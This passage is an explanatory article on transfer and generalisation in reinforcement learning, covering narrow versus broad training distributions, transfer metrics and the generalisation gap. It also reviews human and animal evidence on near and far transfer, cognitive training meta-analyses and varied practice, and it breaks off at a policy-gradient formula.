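# Transfer in reinforcement learning: narrow source tasks and broad training distributions

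## What is transfer, and what makes a source of training narrow or broad?

Transfer in reinforcement learning is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Researchers train an agent on a source task, then test it or train it further on a target task. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm or a language model that writes code. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023) note in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents built to solve one task get markedly worse when even minor aspects of the environment change. Training on many varied tasks often gives better results on new ones, provided the training tasks vary in the features that will differ in the new tasks.

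*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning which sequences of actions bring the most cumulative reward. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and has to work out from many such rewards which actions were worth repeating, because nobody shows it the right ones.

### A grid world with a key and a door

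A simple example is a room laid out as an eight-by-eight grid, with a wall down the middle and one locked door in the wall. The agent and a key start on the left, and the exit is on the right. At each step the agent observes the *state*, which consists of its square, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. It then chooses an *action*: move one square in any of four directions, pick up the key, or unlock the door. Reaching the exit gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and the episode ends after at most 100 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so the expected return in this room is the success rate.

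A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An untrained agent moves at random and rarely gets through the door. When it does, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more probable, and the policy improves over thousands of episodes.

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, write one with episodes as a tuple of six items:

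$$M = (S, A, p, r, \Delta s_0, S_f)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. $\Delta s_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $S_f$ contains the states that end an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many authors add a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an exit 20 steps away is worth about 0.82.

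### From one room to a family of rooms

One room is one MDP, and a question about transfer needs several. The standard device is the contextual MDP. A context $c$ holds the settings that define one variant of the task: the floor plan, the place of the key, its colour, how slippery the floor is, which square counts as the exit. The environment draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's score on the whole family as an average over that distribution,

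$$R(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, M_c)\right]$$

where $M_c$ is the single room that context $c$ produces. The contexts an agent meets in training, with their frequencies, make up its training distribution. Training in one room is the special case where $p(c)$ puts all its weight on one value.

A training distribution is broad if it covers many values of the features that could differ at test time, and narrow if it covers few. A distribution can be broad in one feature and narrow in another, so a description of its breadth should name the feature. For example, a set of rooms with one floor plan and a thousand wall colours is broad in colour but narrow in layout, which makes it a narrow source for testing on new floor plans.

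More hours of training do not make a source broader. Suppose an agent spends a thousand hours in one room with a fixed start. The extra data helps it reach the exit more reliably. But a memorised list of moves (four right, pick up, two down and so on) earns the full return in that room, and it will never fail there, however many episodes the agent plays. An agent that looks for the key and walks to it earns the same return, so the reward cannot distinguish the two policies until the key appears somewhere new. One hour in each of a thousand different rooms would provide the same amount of experience from a much broader source.

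Kirk and colleagues therefore treat the number of contexts and the number of samples as separate limits. The same distinction applies when choosing whether to add attempts, tasks or whole environments. Their running example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. In the standard protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels, or about 125,000 steps per level, and is then tested on levels from the full range.

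### Four relations between training and test

The mildest test of transfer uses new contexts from the same distribution. For example, an agent trains on 200 rooms from a generator and is then tested on new rooms from the same generator, so the test rooms resemble the ones it trained on. The Procgen benchmark tests agents this way.

The test contexts can also lie outside the training range, as when the training rooms were six to ten squares across and the test room is twenty. Kirk and colleagues call this extrapolation. They also describe an intermediate case, in which every feature takes a familiar value but the combination is new. For example, an agent might train with red keys in small rooms and blue keys in large ones, then be tested with a blue key in a small room. This training gives the agent no evidence that colour and size can vary independently.

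A different task with the same interface has the same observations and actions but a different goal. In the same grid, with the same six actions, the agent might now earn reward for carrying the key back to the starting square, with the door left shut. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to show that source and target can differ in any component of the MDP. They can differ in the positions available to the runner, the range of torques at its joints, the physics, or the reward, which may count distance alone or subtract a penalty for acceleration. Whether a new goal counts as a new task or a new context depends partly on the training. If the agent practised many goals, with some signal of which one applied, a further goal is another draw from the same family. If it practised one goal and the test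 gives no signal of the change, it cannot tell that the goal is different.

Transfer is hardest when the target is a different task with a different interface, such as a robot arm that receives camera images and sends out motor commands. A policy for the grid can't take in images or produce motor commands. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that transfer then requires functions that map the target's states and actions onto the source's, so the designer must know how the two tasks are related. Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2023), in *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a less strict alternative, which is to keep some of the trained network's internal representations and learn the rest from scratch. This can work across less related tasks because the representations only have to be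 useful for further learning, even if the best behaviour differs between the two tasks.

### Measuring transfer

Let $f_0(n)$ be the expected return on the target, after $n$ episodes of training there, of an agent that started from scratch. Let $f_S(n)$ be the same for an agent that trained on source $S$ first. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out several ways of comparing the two curves, of which these are the most used:

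- initial advantage, or "jumpstart": $f_S(0) - f_0(0)$
- time saved to a threshold $\delta$: $n_0(\delta) - n_S(\delta)$, where $n(\delta)$ is the first $n$ at which $f(n) \geq \delta$
- final advantage: $f_S(N) - f_0(N)$, with $N$ large enough for both curves to have flattened

The zero-shot score is $f_S(0)$ on its own, the result on the target with no further training.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. The target is a family of key-and-door rooms where the key can be in any of several places. One agent has trained in a single room, and the route it memorised happens to work in 30% of the target rooms. Another agent has trained in many rooms that had keys but no doors.

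| Earlier training | Success at start | Episodes to reach 80% | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10,000 | 95% |
| One room with a door | 30% | 12,000 | 85% |
| Many rooms without doors | 2% | 4,000 | 95% |

The single room is much the better source by initial advantage, with 0.28 against 0. But the agent trained there then reaches the threshold 2,000 episodes later than one trained from scratch, because it keeps following its old route instead of exploring, and its final success rate is 10 points lower. Training in the rooms without doors doesn't change the initial or final success rate, but the agent reaches the threshold 6,000 episodes sooner. Which source to prefer therefore depends on whether the agent will go on training. The choice of threshold also matters, since the single-room agent would pass a threshold of 25% before its first episode.

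Measures of transfer also disagree in real experiments. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), none of the four transfer set-ups improved the agent's initial performance on the target game. Without transfer, the agent needed 435 epochs (blocks of training) to reach the threshold score. Two set-ups reduced this to 357 and 319 epochs, and the other two increased it to 746 and 872. The set-up that took 319 epochs collected 1.36 times as much total reward as training without transfer, less than the 1.56 times collected by the one that took 357.

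Whether transfer saves time also depends on whether the time spent on source tasks is counted. Taylor and Stone observe that most transfer methods leave it out. Narvekar and colleagues call this weak transfer, and use strong transfer for the measure that includes source time. If training in the rooms without doors took 9,000 episodes, the total with transfer is 13,000, more than the 10,000 needed to learn the target task from scratch. With two such target tasks, transfer is faster, taking 17,000 episodes in total instead of 20,000.

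The generalisation gap compares two sets of contexts for one policy, where the measures above compare two histories of training:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, M|_{C_{train}}) - R(\pi, M|_{C_{test}})$$

The generalization gap is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on new contexts from the same distribution. A policy that succeeds in 99% of its training rooms and 90% of new ones has a gap of 0.09. A policy that succeeds in 70% and 69% has a gap of only 0.01, even though it performs worse in both. A policy that moves at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore want the gap reported alongside the test score, never instead of it, though they accept that a small gap is useful when a user needs assurance that performance won't drop after deployment.

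Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, which gives it some ability at a wide range of tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that earn more reward more probable. These rewards are often verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes them, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes a test. The base model, which is the language model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under discussion, therefore replaces the agent trained "from scratch" in the formulas above. Most of a language model's tasks also use text as both input and output, which largely removes the problem of mismatched interfaces.

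### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer is a training gain that carries over to a closely similar task, such as a new floor plan. Far transfer is a gain on a task that shares little with the training. Psychologists make the same distinction for people. Negative transfer means that training on the source makes performance on the target worse than it would have been without that training. Whether transfer is positive or negative can depend on the measure. For the single room in the table, transfer is positive at the start and negative from then on.

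"Closely similar" and "shares little" presuppose some distance between tasks, but the field has no accepted measure of it. Visús and colleagues sort the candidates into two families. One family, the structural measures, compares the parts of the two MDPs. For example, one structural measure takes the average squared difference between the two reward functions over all state-action pairs. Suppose the grid world has 1,000 such pairs, two of which lead into the exit, and reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 in the source task and −1 in the target. The rewards differ by 2 on those two pairs, so the distance is only $(4 + 4)/1000 = 0.008$. Yet a policy that has mastered the source earns the worst possible return on the target every time. Other structural measures would compare the transitions or the states, and could order the same tasks differently.

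The alternative is to measure distance by performance, so that two tasks are close if training on one helps with the other. Visús and colleagues regard this as the most accurate approach, but in its full form it requires running the transfer experiment first, so it can't help choose a source. It also makes it circular to claim that skills transfer well between close tasks, because "close" already means "transfers well". Visús and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best measure, since the outcome depends on the method of transfer as well as on the tasks.

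The difficulty persists with current systems. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent only on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and tracked its reward on three environments kept out of training: database queries, household chores described in text, and tasks in everyday apps. They then checked which of two measures of similarity to WebShop better matched the improvements. One compared behaviours that a second language model had tagged in the agent's attempts, such as revising a plan after a failure. The other compared gradients, the directions in which data from each environment would push the model's weights. The rank correlation with improvement was 0.60 for the tagged behaviours and 0.18 for the gradients. When they excluded mistakes and counted only desirable behaviours, the correlation for tagged behaviours fell to −0.52, meaning that the agent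 tended to improve least in the environments that looked most like WebShop. These correlations pool successive checkpoints over just three environments, so they are weak evidence for preferring one measure in general, but they do show that the answer depends heavily on what is compared.

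## How far do skills transfer in people and animals, and does varied practice help?

Many nineteenth-century schools justified teaching Latin and geometry by the doctrine of formal discipline. According to this doctrine, the mind has general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and hard study of one subject strengthens them for every other use. Enough Latin would therefore help a pupil reason better about law or business, which would be far transfer from a narrow source.

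Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine by giving people practice at one task and measuring their performance on others before and after. They chose very similar tasks, for which the doctrine should have been easiest to confirm.

### Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments

In one experiment, six people judged the areas of pieces of paper by eye. The test set included 13 rectangles and 27 triangles, circles and irregular shapes, all between 20 and 90 square centimetres. Each person then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after every guess, and took the test again after one to two thousand guesses.

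By the end of practice, their average error on rectangles of the tested sizes was about 4 square centimetres or less. On the other shapes, four of the six people had improved and two had got worse. One person's average error on those shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2. Another's rose from 17.0 to 20.0, even though that person's error on rectangles had fallen to about 4 with practice. For five of the six, the change from the first test to the second was more favourable on the test rectangles than on the other shapes.

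In the other main experiment, five people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on printed pages. They took tests on words with other pairs of letters, on misspelled words and on a sheet of scattered capitals. Speed tended to carry over better than accuracy. Accuracy improved most clearly on words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. Because people may improve simply by repeating a test, Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who did not practise in between. Their times fell by 5 to 14%, so a trained person's gain in speed counts as transfer only if it is larger than that.

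After one person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, their time on the task fell from 617 seconds to 431 and their errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, their time barely changed and their errors rose from 15 to 50. In reinforcement learning terms, this is near transfer in which almost none of the gain in speed carries over and the transfer in accuracy is negative.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in both tasks, which became the theory of common elements. An element could be a letter, a pattern of eye movements or a habit of thought. The person whose error on other shapes fell to 5.2 had noticed that they tended to guess too low and had begun to correct for it, and that correction works for triangles as well as rectangles.

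The evidence was thin by modern standards, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against relying on any individual record. The theory also risks being circular, as does measuring task distance by transfer, because nobody can list the elements of a task in advance. The experiments measured only how well people did on the new task, which corresponds to initial advantage. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practice might leave that score unchanged but still help people learn the new task faster.

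### What counts as far?

A century of further experiments did not settle the argument. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this on researchers using the word "far" loosely and proposed nine dimensions on which training and test can differ.

Three of these concern what transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The change in performance may be in speed, accuracy or approach. The memory demands depend on whether people are told which method to use or must recall and select it themselves. The other six describe the setting: the subject matter, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose (such as schoolwork or shopping), the social setting (alone or in a group) and the modality (such as writing or speech). When a pupil learns percentages in class and uses them in an exam the next day, the two situations are similar on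 all nine, but using percentages ten years later to compare two mortgages differs greatly from the original lesson on at least three.

Barnett and Ceci therefore argued that no single number can describe how much far transfer people show. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests under other important ones. Their objection applies to the largest body of modern evidence, which is summarized as a single number.

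### The meta-analyses of cognitive training

Cognitive training, the modern successor to formal discipline, uses exercises, games or lessons meant to raise general mental ability. Many programmes target working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. In the n-back task, for example, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier.

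*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It covers 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The training programmes were working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exergames, which combine mental games with physical exercise. Memory tests measured near transfer, but only for working-memory training, because studies of the other programmes rarely included a near-transfer test. Tests of reasoning, language, processing speed and school attainment measured far transfer.

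The measure in each case was Hedges' *g*, the extra gain of the trained group in standard deviations:

$$g = \frac{(\text{gain of trained group}) - (\text{gain of control group})}{\text{standard deviation before training}} \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of participants, and the last factor removes a small upward bias in small studies. Suppose a trained group of 20 rises from 100 to 106 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, while a control group of 20 rises from 100 to 103. Then $g$ is $(6-3)/15 \times 0.98$, or about 0.20.

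| Average effect | All studies | Active controls only | Corrected for publication bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The "active controls" column deals with placebo effects. People who train expect to improve, and may try harder at the second test. A control group that simply waits has no such expectation, so a comparison with it credits the training with the effect of the expectation. Sala and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only those control groups that had an engaging and mentally demanding activity of their own, such as searching for targets in a display. Watching videos or filling in questionnaires did not qualify. (For exergames, the active controls did physical exercise alone.)

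Publication bias arises because journals accept positive findings more readily than null ones. A small study can reach statistical significance only with a large estimate. The median study in this field had about 20 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of around 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with the same probability would take about 175 people per group. The small studies that are published therefore tend to overestimate the effect.

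The main correction uses this pattern. It fits a line through the published studies, giving more weight to the precise ones:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, which is large when the study is small. If small studies report bigger effects, the line slopes upwards. The intercept $b_0$ is then the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. When this test (PET) finds evidence of a real effect, a second version (PEESE) replaces the standard error with its square. Where both gave implausible answers, Sala and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many unfavourable studies are missing from one side of the scatter, adds them and averages again. For action video games, for instance, PET gave an effect of −0.42, which would mean that the games did serious harm to the mind. Trim-and-fill added 11 missing studies and gave −0.01.

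These choices involve judgement. When PET found no positive effect, Sala and colleagues generally took the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But the result doesn't depend much on this rule, because restricting the analysis to studies with active controls already reduces the far-transfer effect to 0.04, before any correction for publication bias.

The second-order analysis also tested whether the programmes differed. The ten averages for far transfer, each for one programme and population, varied no more than expected by chance. Sala and colleagues took this to mean the true effect is zero for all of them. But some programmes had much less evidence than others. Only three samples compared chess with an active control, and only four did so for video games in older adults, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit in those cases. All the tests came immediately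 after training, so the analysis does not cover delayed effects.

Near transfer remained after both corrections, at 0.49 in typically developing children and 0.14 in adults. Sala and colleagues doubt that even this reflects a larger working memory. People with more working memory also tend to reason better, so training that enlarged it should have raised reasoning scores too. They think it more likely that people learned ways of doing memory tasks, as the theory of common elements would predict.

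### The dispute over what the average means

Many researchers in the field still considered the question open. In 2019, 48 of them, with C. Shawn Green as first author, published recommendations for better studies and called for more funding. They argued that each type of training will have its own pattern of effects, so a category such as "brain training" is too broad to be useful for analysis. They added that the lack of common methods made results hard to compare, either directly or in a meta-analysis.

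Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, replied that this treats a testable hypothesis as a premise. If programmes differ, their results should vary by more than sampling error, but they do not. To show how misleading variation can be, they used a simulation from a statistics textbook, which generated 30 studies of about 40 people each from one true correlation of 0.33. The results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 11 were not statistically significant. A reader could easily invent reasons why the effect appeared in some organisations and not others.

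Gobet and Sala also rejected the suggestion that training helps only some people. If the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and there is no reason to expect memory exercises to damage reasoning.

Gobet and Sala have the stronger case on the average effect, but their statement that "far-transfer effects do not exist" goes further than the data, which concern particular programmes. The analysis also depends on how researchers classify controls, as a dispute over music lessons shows. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed a data set in which Sala and Gobet had found an effect of 0.184 overall and only 0.056 against active controls. In some of those studies, the active controls had practised the skill being tested. For example, 18 comparisons tested music pupils on the sounds of words against children who had trained on them. A difference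 of zero in such a study would mean that music lessons helped with language as much as language lessons did. The reanalysis gave a far-transfer effect of 0.234. That figure pools passive and active controls, so some of it may still be due to expectation, but the objection to the comparison is sound.

Later meta-analyses have mostly confirmed the gap between near and far transfer. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, pooled six meta-analyses of randomised trials and found a gain in working memory of 0.335. Memory exercises did no better than mindfulness, physical activity or video games. The theory of common elements has trouble explaining this result, since mindfulness has little in common with a memory test. The result would make sense if part of the gain came from participants expecting to improve, since all the programmes can raise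 that expectation.

An October 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, looked at people with mild cognitive impairment. The effect on far transfer some time after training was 0.02, based on five trials with 397 participants. The effect on everyday functioning immediately after training was −0.16 across three trials, with a margin of error wide enough to include a moderate benefit.

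*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares span tasks, where people recall a list after a short delay, with updating tasks such as n-back, where the list keeps changing. Across 55 studies and 3,492 people, updating practice improved span by 0.176, while span practice improved updating by only 0.048. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall (p = 0.073), but was clear in children and adolescents (0.362 against −0.056). A theory of shared elements alone does not explain this difference, because two tasks have the same elements in common whichever one comes first. Fu and colleagues suggest that the more demanding task exercises everything the easier one needs, and more.

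The same analysis found a gain of 0.120 on tests outside memory after updating practice and 0.008 after span practice. The 0.120 should not count as evidence against Sala and colleagues, because it matches their uncorrected average and the analysis accepted studies with any kind of control group.

All these programmes are narrow in one respect or another, but some researchers have tried programmes that exercise several mental abilities at once. Gobet and Sala found too few studies of such programmes for a meta-analysis, and no convincing evidence of far transfer in those. Adding more kinds of exercise is apparently not enough if none of them resembles what people will later have to do.

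### Schooling and intelligence

School is a far broader source than any training programme, and it raises scores on intelligence tests. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. Because cleverer children stay in school longer, the studies had to separate the effect of schooling from that of existing ability, and they did so in three ways. Studies that adjusted for intelligence scores from before the schooling in question found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Studies of laws that forced some year groups to stay on longer found a gain of about 2.1 points, and comparisons of children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date found about 5.2.

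With a standard deviation of 15, these gains range from 0.08 to 0.35 standard deviations per year. The middle figure is close to the uncorrected far-transfer effect of cognitive training, but the gains from schooling accumulate over years and don't depend on anyone expecting an experiment to help them. Schooling also takes far more time. The median training programme in the studies that Fu and colleagues collected lasted seven hours, about a day or two of class time.

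Sala and colleagues argue from this finding that if years of school have only a small effect on overall ability, a few weeks of games can hardly have a larger one. The argument is persuasive about games, but schooling is still an example of a broad source with measurable general benefits.

It is less certain whether the benefits amount to far transfer. Intelligence tests contain vocabulary, arithmetic and timed puzzles, all of which schools teach or rehearse. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, studied 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a range of tests around age 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular test scores, rather than through a general ability underlying them all. This suggests that school works by teaching many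 skills, some of which are also tested.

### Analogies and the need for a hint

People often have knowledge that would solve a new problem but don't notice that it applies. *Transfer*, a review of teaching in the life sciences, distinguishes this from never having learned the material and from recognising that it is relevant but being unable to use it. A test score doesn't show which of these three difficulties a student had.

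*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) reports the standard experiment for separating the ability to notice that an earlier solution is relevant from the ability to apply it. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students found this unaided. Other students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About 30% of them then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenter suggested that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

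So nearly half of the students understood the story well enough to use it but did not think to do so. Their zero-shot score without the hint would have greatly underestimated what they knew. In Barnett and Ceci's scheme, the hint changes only the memory demands of the test.

Studying more examples can partly replace a hint. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had students read and compare two stories that shared the same solution but differed in setting. These students solved the tumour problem without a hint more often than students who had read only one story, and those who described the common principle well did best. A second story helps separate the principle from details such as the fortress and the soldiers, because only the principle appears in both. This is broad training on a tiny scale, but the comparison mattered too, since people who read two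 stories one after the other without comparing them gained much less.

An early experiment suggests that instruction can supply the principle directly. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), Charles Judd had boys throw darts at a target under 12 inches of water, where refraction makes it appear out of place. The boys who had first learned how refraction works did no better than the others at this depth. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making errors they had learned from practice at 12 inches.

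### Harlow's monkeys

The clearest case of broad training comes from animals. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harry Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys a series of 344 simple problems. Each problem used two objects the monkey had not seen before, with food always under the same one. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects and the monkey had to start again.

On the first trial of each problem, the monkey can only guess. The guess reveals which object has the food, so a monkey that understands the game should choose correctly from the second trial on, by staying with the first object if it had food and switching if it didn't. On the earliest problems, the monkeys did only slightly better than chance on the second trial and needed many trials to settle on the right object. By the last 56 problems, they were right on about 97% of second trials.

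Harlow called this learning to learn. Knowing one pair of objects was no help with the next, so the skill that carried over was a way of using one trial's result. Thorndike and Woodworth had not measured this kind of benefit. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* makes the same point against the sceptics, arguing that researchers who test only whether people use old procedures in new settings will miss cases where earlier experience prepares people to learn.

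Harlow's result is consistent with the null findings on cognitive training because it involved much nearer transfer. Every problem had two objects, one reward and the same rule. In contextual MDP terms, the monkeys trained on several hundred contexts from one distribution and then did well on new contexts from that distribution. The experiment didn't test whether they had become better at anything else. Their skill grew with the number of problems, but no comparison group spent the same number of trials on only a few pairs of objects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more practice.

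Human adults bring a much longer history of this sort to any experiment. This complicates every comparison with a machine that starts from nothing, including the well-known comparisons on the video games Breakout and Pong.

### What varied practice does

Experiments on varied practice supply the missing comparison, because they hold the amount of practice roughly constant and change only its variety. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization*, point out that "variety" covers four different things:

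- *numerosity*, the number of different examples
- *heterogeneity*, how much the examples differ from one another
- *situational diversity*, variation in the surroundings, which may have nothing to do with the task
- *scheduling*, whether practice mixes the examples or takes them in blocks

Numerosity, the number of different examples a learner encounters, can be tested on its own. *Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy* reports a study by Plante and colleagues of grammar lessons for children with developmental language disorder. One group heard 24 different verbs once each, and the other heard 12 verbs twice each. Only the group that heard 24 verbs showed a treatment effect.

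Varying the situation can help learners even when the variation carries no information. *All the Right Noises* describes an experiment in which adults solved puzzles about systems of gears on a screen. For half of them, the puzzles kept appearing in different places. Both groups eventually found a shortcut to the answer, but the group whose puzzles changed place found it sooner.

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested whether the order of examples affects learning. Students saw six landscapes by each of 12 unfamiliar painters. For half of the painters, the six pictures came in a row, and for the rest they were mixed with other painters' work. When students then saw new pictures, they named the correct painter about 61% of the time for the mixed painters and 35% for those shown in a row. Since every painter contributed six pictures, neither the number of examples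 nor their content can explain the difference. Mixing the painters puts different styles side by side, which makes it easier to see what distinguishes them.

The best-known result in motor learning comes from *Specific and Varied Practice of Motor Skill* (Kerr and Booth, 1978). Eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see as they threw. One group practised only at 3 feet, and the other practised at 2 and 4 feet. Both groups then took a test at 3 feet, and the group that had practised at 2 and 4 feet was more accurate.

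In *Distant Transfer in Coincident Timing as a Function of Variability of Practice*, Catalano and Kleiner (1984) tested people at speeds outside the range they had practised. People had to press a button when a moving light reached the end of a track. The varied group practised with lights moving at 5, 7, 9 and 11 miles per hour, and each constant group practised at just one of those speeds. The varied group made smaller errors than the constant groups when tested at 1, 3, 13 and 15 miles per hour.

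During practice, the varied group had done worse. This is common in such experiments, and Raviv and colleagues treat slower initial learning and better later generalisation as a general feature of variable training. Progress during training can therefore be a misleading measure of a method. Most of Kornell and Bjork's students believed that seeing each painter's work in a block had helped them at least as much as seeing it mixed with others' work, even after a test on which they had done better with the mixed painters. Too much variety at the start can also hinder learning. A further study in *Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy* suggests that children with developmental language disorder may do better when variability rises gradually than when it is at its maximum from the start.

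Speech learning is the closest parallel to varying an irrelevant feature so that the learner stops relying on it. Japanese has no contrast between *r* and *l*, and Japanese adults often find the two hard to tell apart. According to *How social network heterogeneity facilitates lexical access and lexical prediction*, learners who trained with five speakers did better than learners who trained with one, even though the single-speaker group heard slightly more speech. Infants of 14 months often fail to notice that *buk* and *puk* are different words when they hear them from one speaker, but they succeed when the same amount of exposure comes from 18 speakers. A learner who hears only one voice can't tell which properties of the sound belong to the word and which, such as pitch and accent, belong to the speaker.

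Varying one feature in training can produce wide generalisation even when another stays fixed. *Speech perception as an active cognitive process* describes eight days of training in which listeners heard one synthesised voice and never heard the same word twice. Their recognition of new words in that voice rose from about 20% to about 70%, and they performed at a similar level six months later.

### Schema or similarity?

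The traditional explanation of such results, which Richard Schmidt proposed for motor skills in 1975, is that varied practice teaches a schema, a general rule that relates the conditions of a movement to the action required. For example, a child who practices throwing from 2 and 4 feet can learn how force depends on distance, and use that to work out the throw for 3 or 6 feet. Practicing only from 3 feet doesn't show the child how force should change with distance.

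Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An Instance-Based Model Account of the Benefits of Varied Practice in Visuomotor Skill*, examined the simpler possibility that people store their individual attempts and rely on the ones that most resemble the new task. Varied practice covers a wider range, so it is more likely to include something close to the test. The varied group may then do better without having learned any rule.

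A small calculation shows how this works. Let one group practise at 7 feet and the other at 5 and 9 feet. Let the usefulness of a practice throw at distance $x$ for a test at distance $t$ be

$$s = e^{-c(x-t)^2}$$

where $c$ sets how fast usefulness falls with distance, and take $c = 0.1$. For a test at 11 feet, the constant group's throws score 0.20. The varied group's average is 0.35, because 9 feet is close to 11. For a test at 7 feet, the constant group scores 1 and the varied group 0.67. Similarity alone therefore predicts that varied practice will help at 11 feet and hurt at 7.

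Gorman and Goldstone trained people to launch projectiles at a target on a screen and found an advantage for varied practice that a standard similarity model could not fully explain. They could reproduce the result by assuming that varied practice also makes people generalise more widely, which in the formula means a smaller $c$ for the varied group. With $c = 0.05$, that group's score at 11 feet rises to 0.49. This version still needs no schema, but it assumes that variety changes the learner as well as the stock of examples. The simple formula still can't explain Kerr and Booth's beanbag result, because practice at exactly the tested distance scores 1 whatever the value of $c$, and no other distance can score higher.

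That result has been hard to repeat. In *Limited Generalization with Varied, as Compared to Specific, Practice in Short-Term Motor Learning* (2018), Willey and Liu used the same distances as in the calculation above, and practice and testing all took place within an hour. The varied group never did better at 7 feet. It did slightly better at 11 feet, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and Willey and Liu attributed it to 11 feet being closer to 9 feet than to 7. These results fit the similarity account and do not support the schema account, at least for brief practice by adults.

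The evidence that hearing several speakers helps people learn speech sounds has weakened as well. *High or low?* compared training with four speakers and with one for Greek children and adults learning to tell *sheep* from *ship*. Both age groups improved more during training with one speaker. On a later discrimination test, four speakers did not give the expected advantage, and the children did better after hearing one. That last result is uncertain because the groups of children had differed before training. Brekelmans, Lavan and colleagues (2022) then repeated the original *r* and *l* experiments with 166 Japanese learners, many times the original number. Training worked for both groups, but hearing several speakers gave no clear advantage. If variety of speakers does help adults learn a new contrast, the benefit is probably much smaller than the early experiments implied.

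## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn from a single task?

An agent that earns the full return on one task has learned to act well in the situations it met during that task. That success puts almost no constraint on how it behaves in other situations, and the example of the room with the key and the door shows why.

### Why one task leaves most behaviour undetermined

Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating the gradient of its expected return $J$, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$ so that the return rises:

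$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, A(s,a)\right]$$

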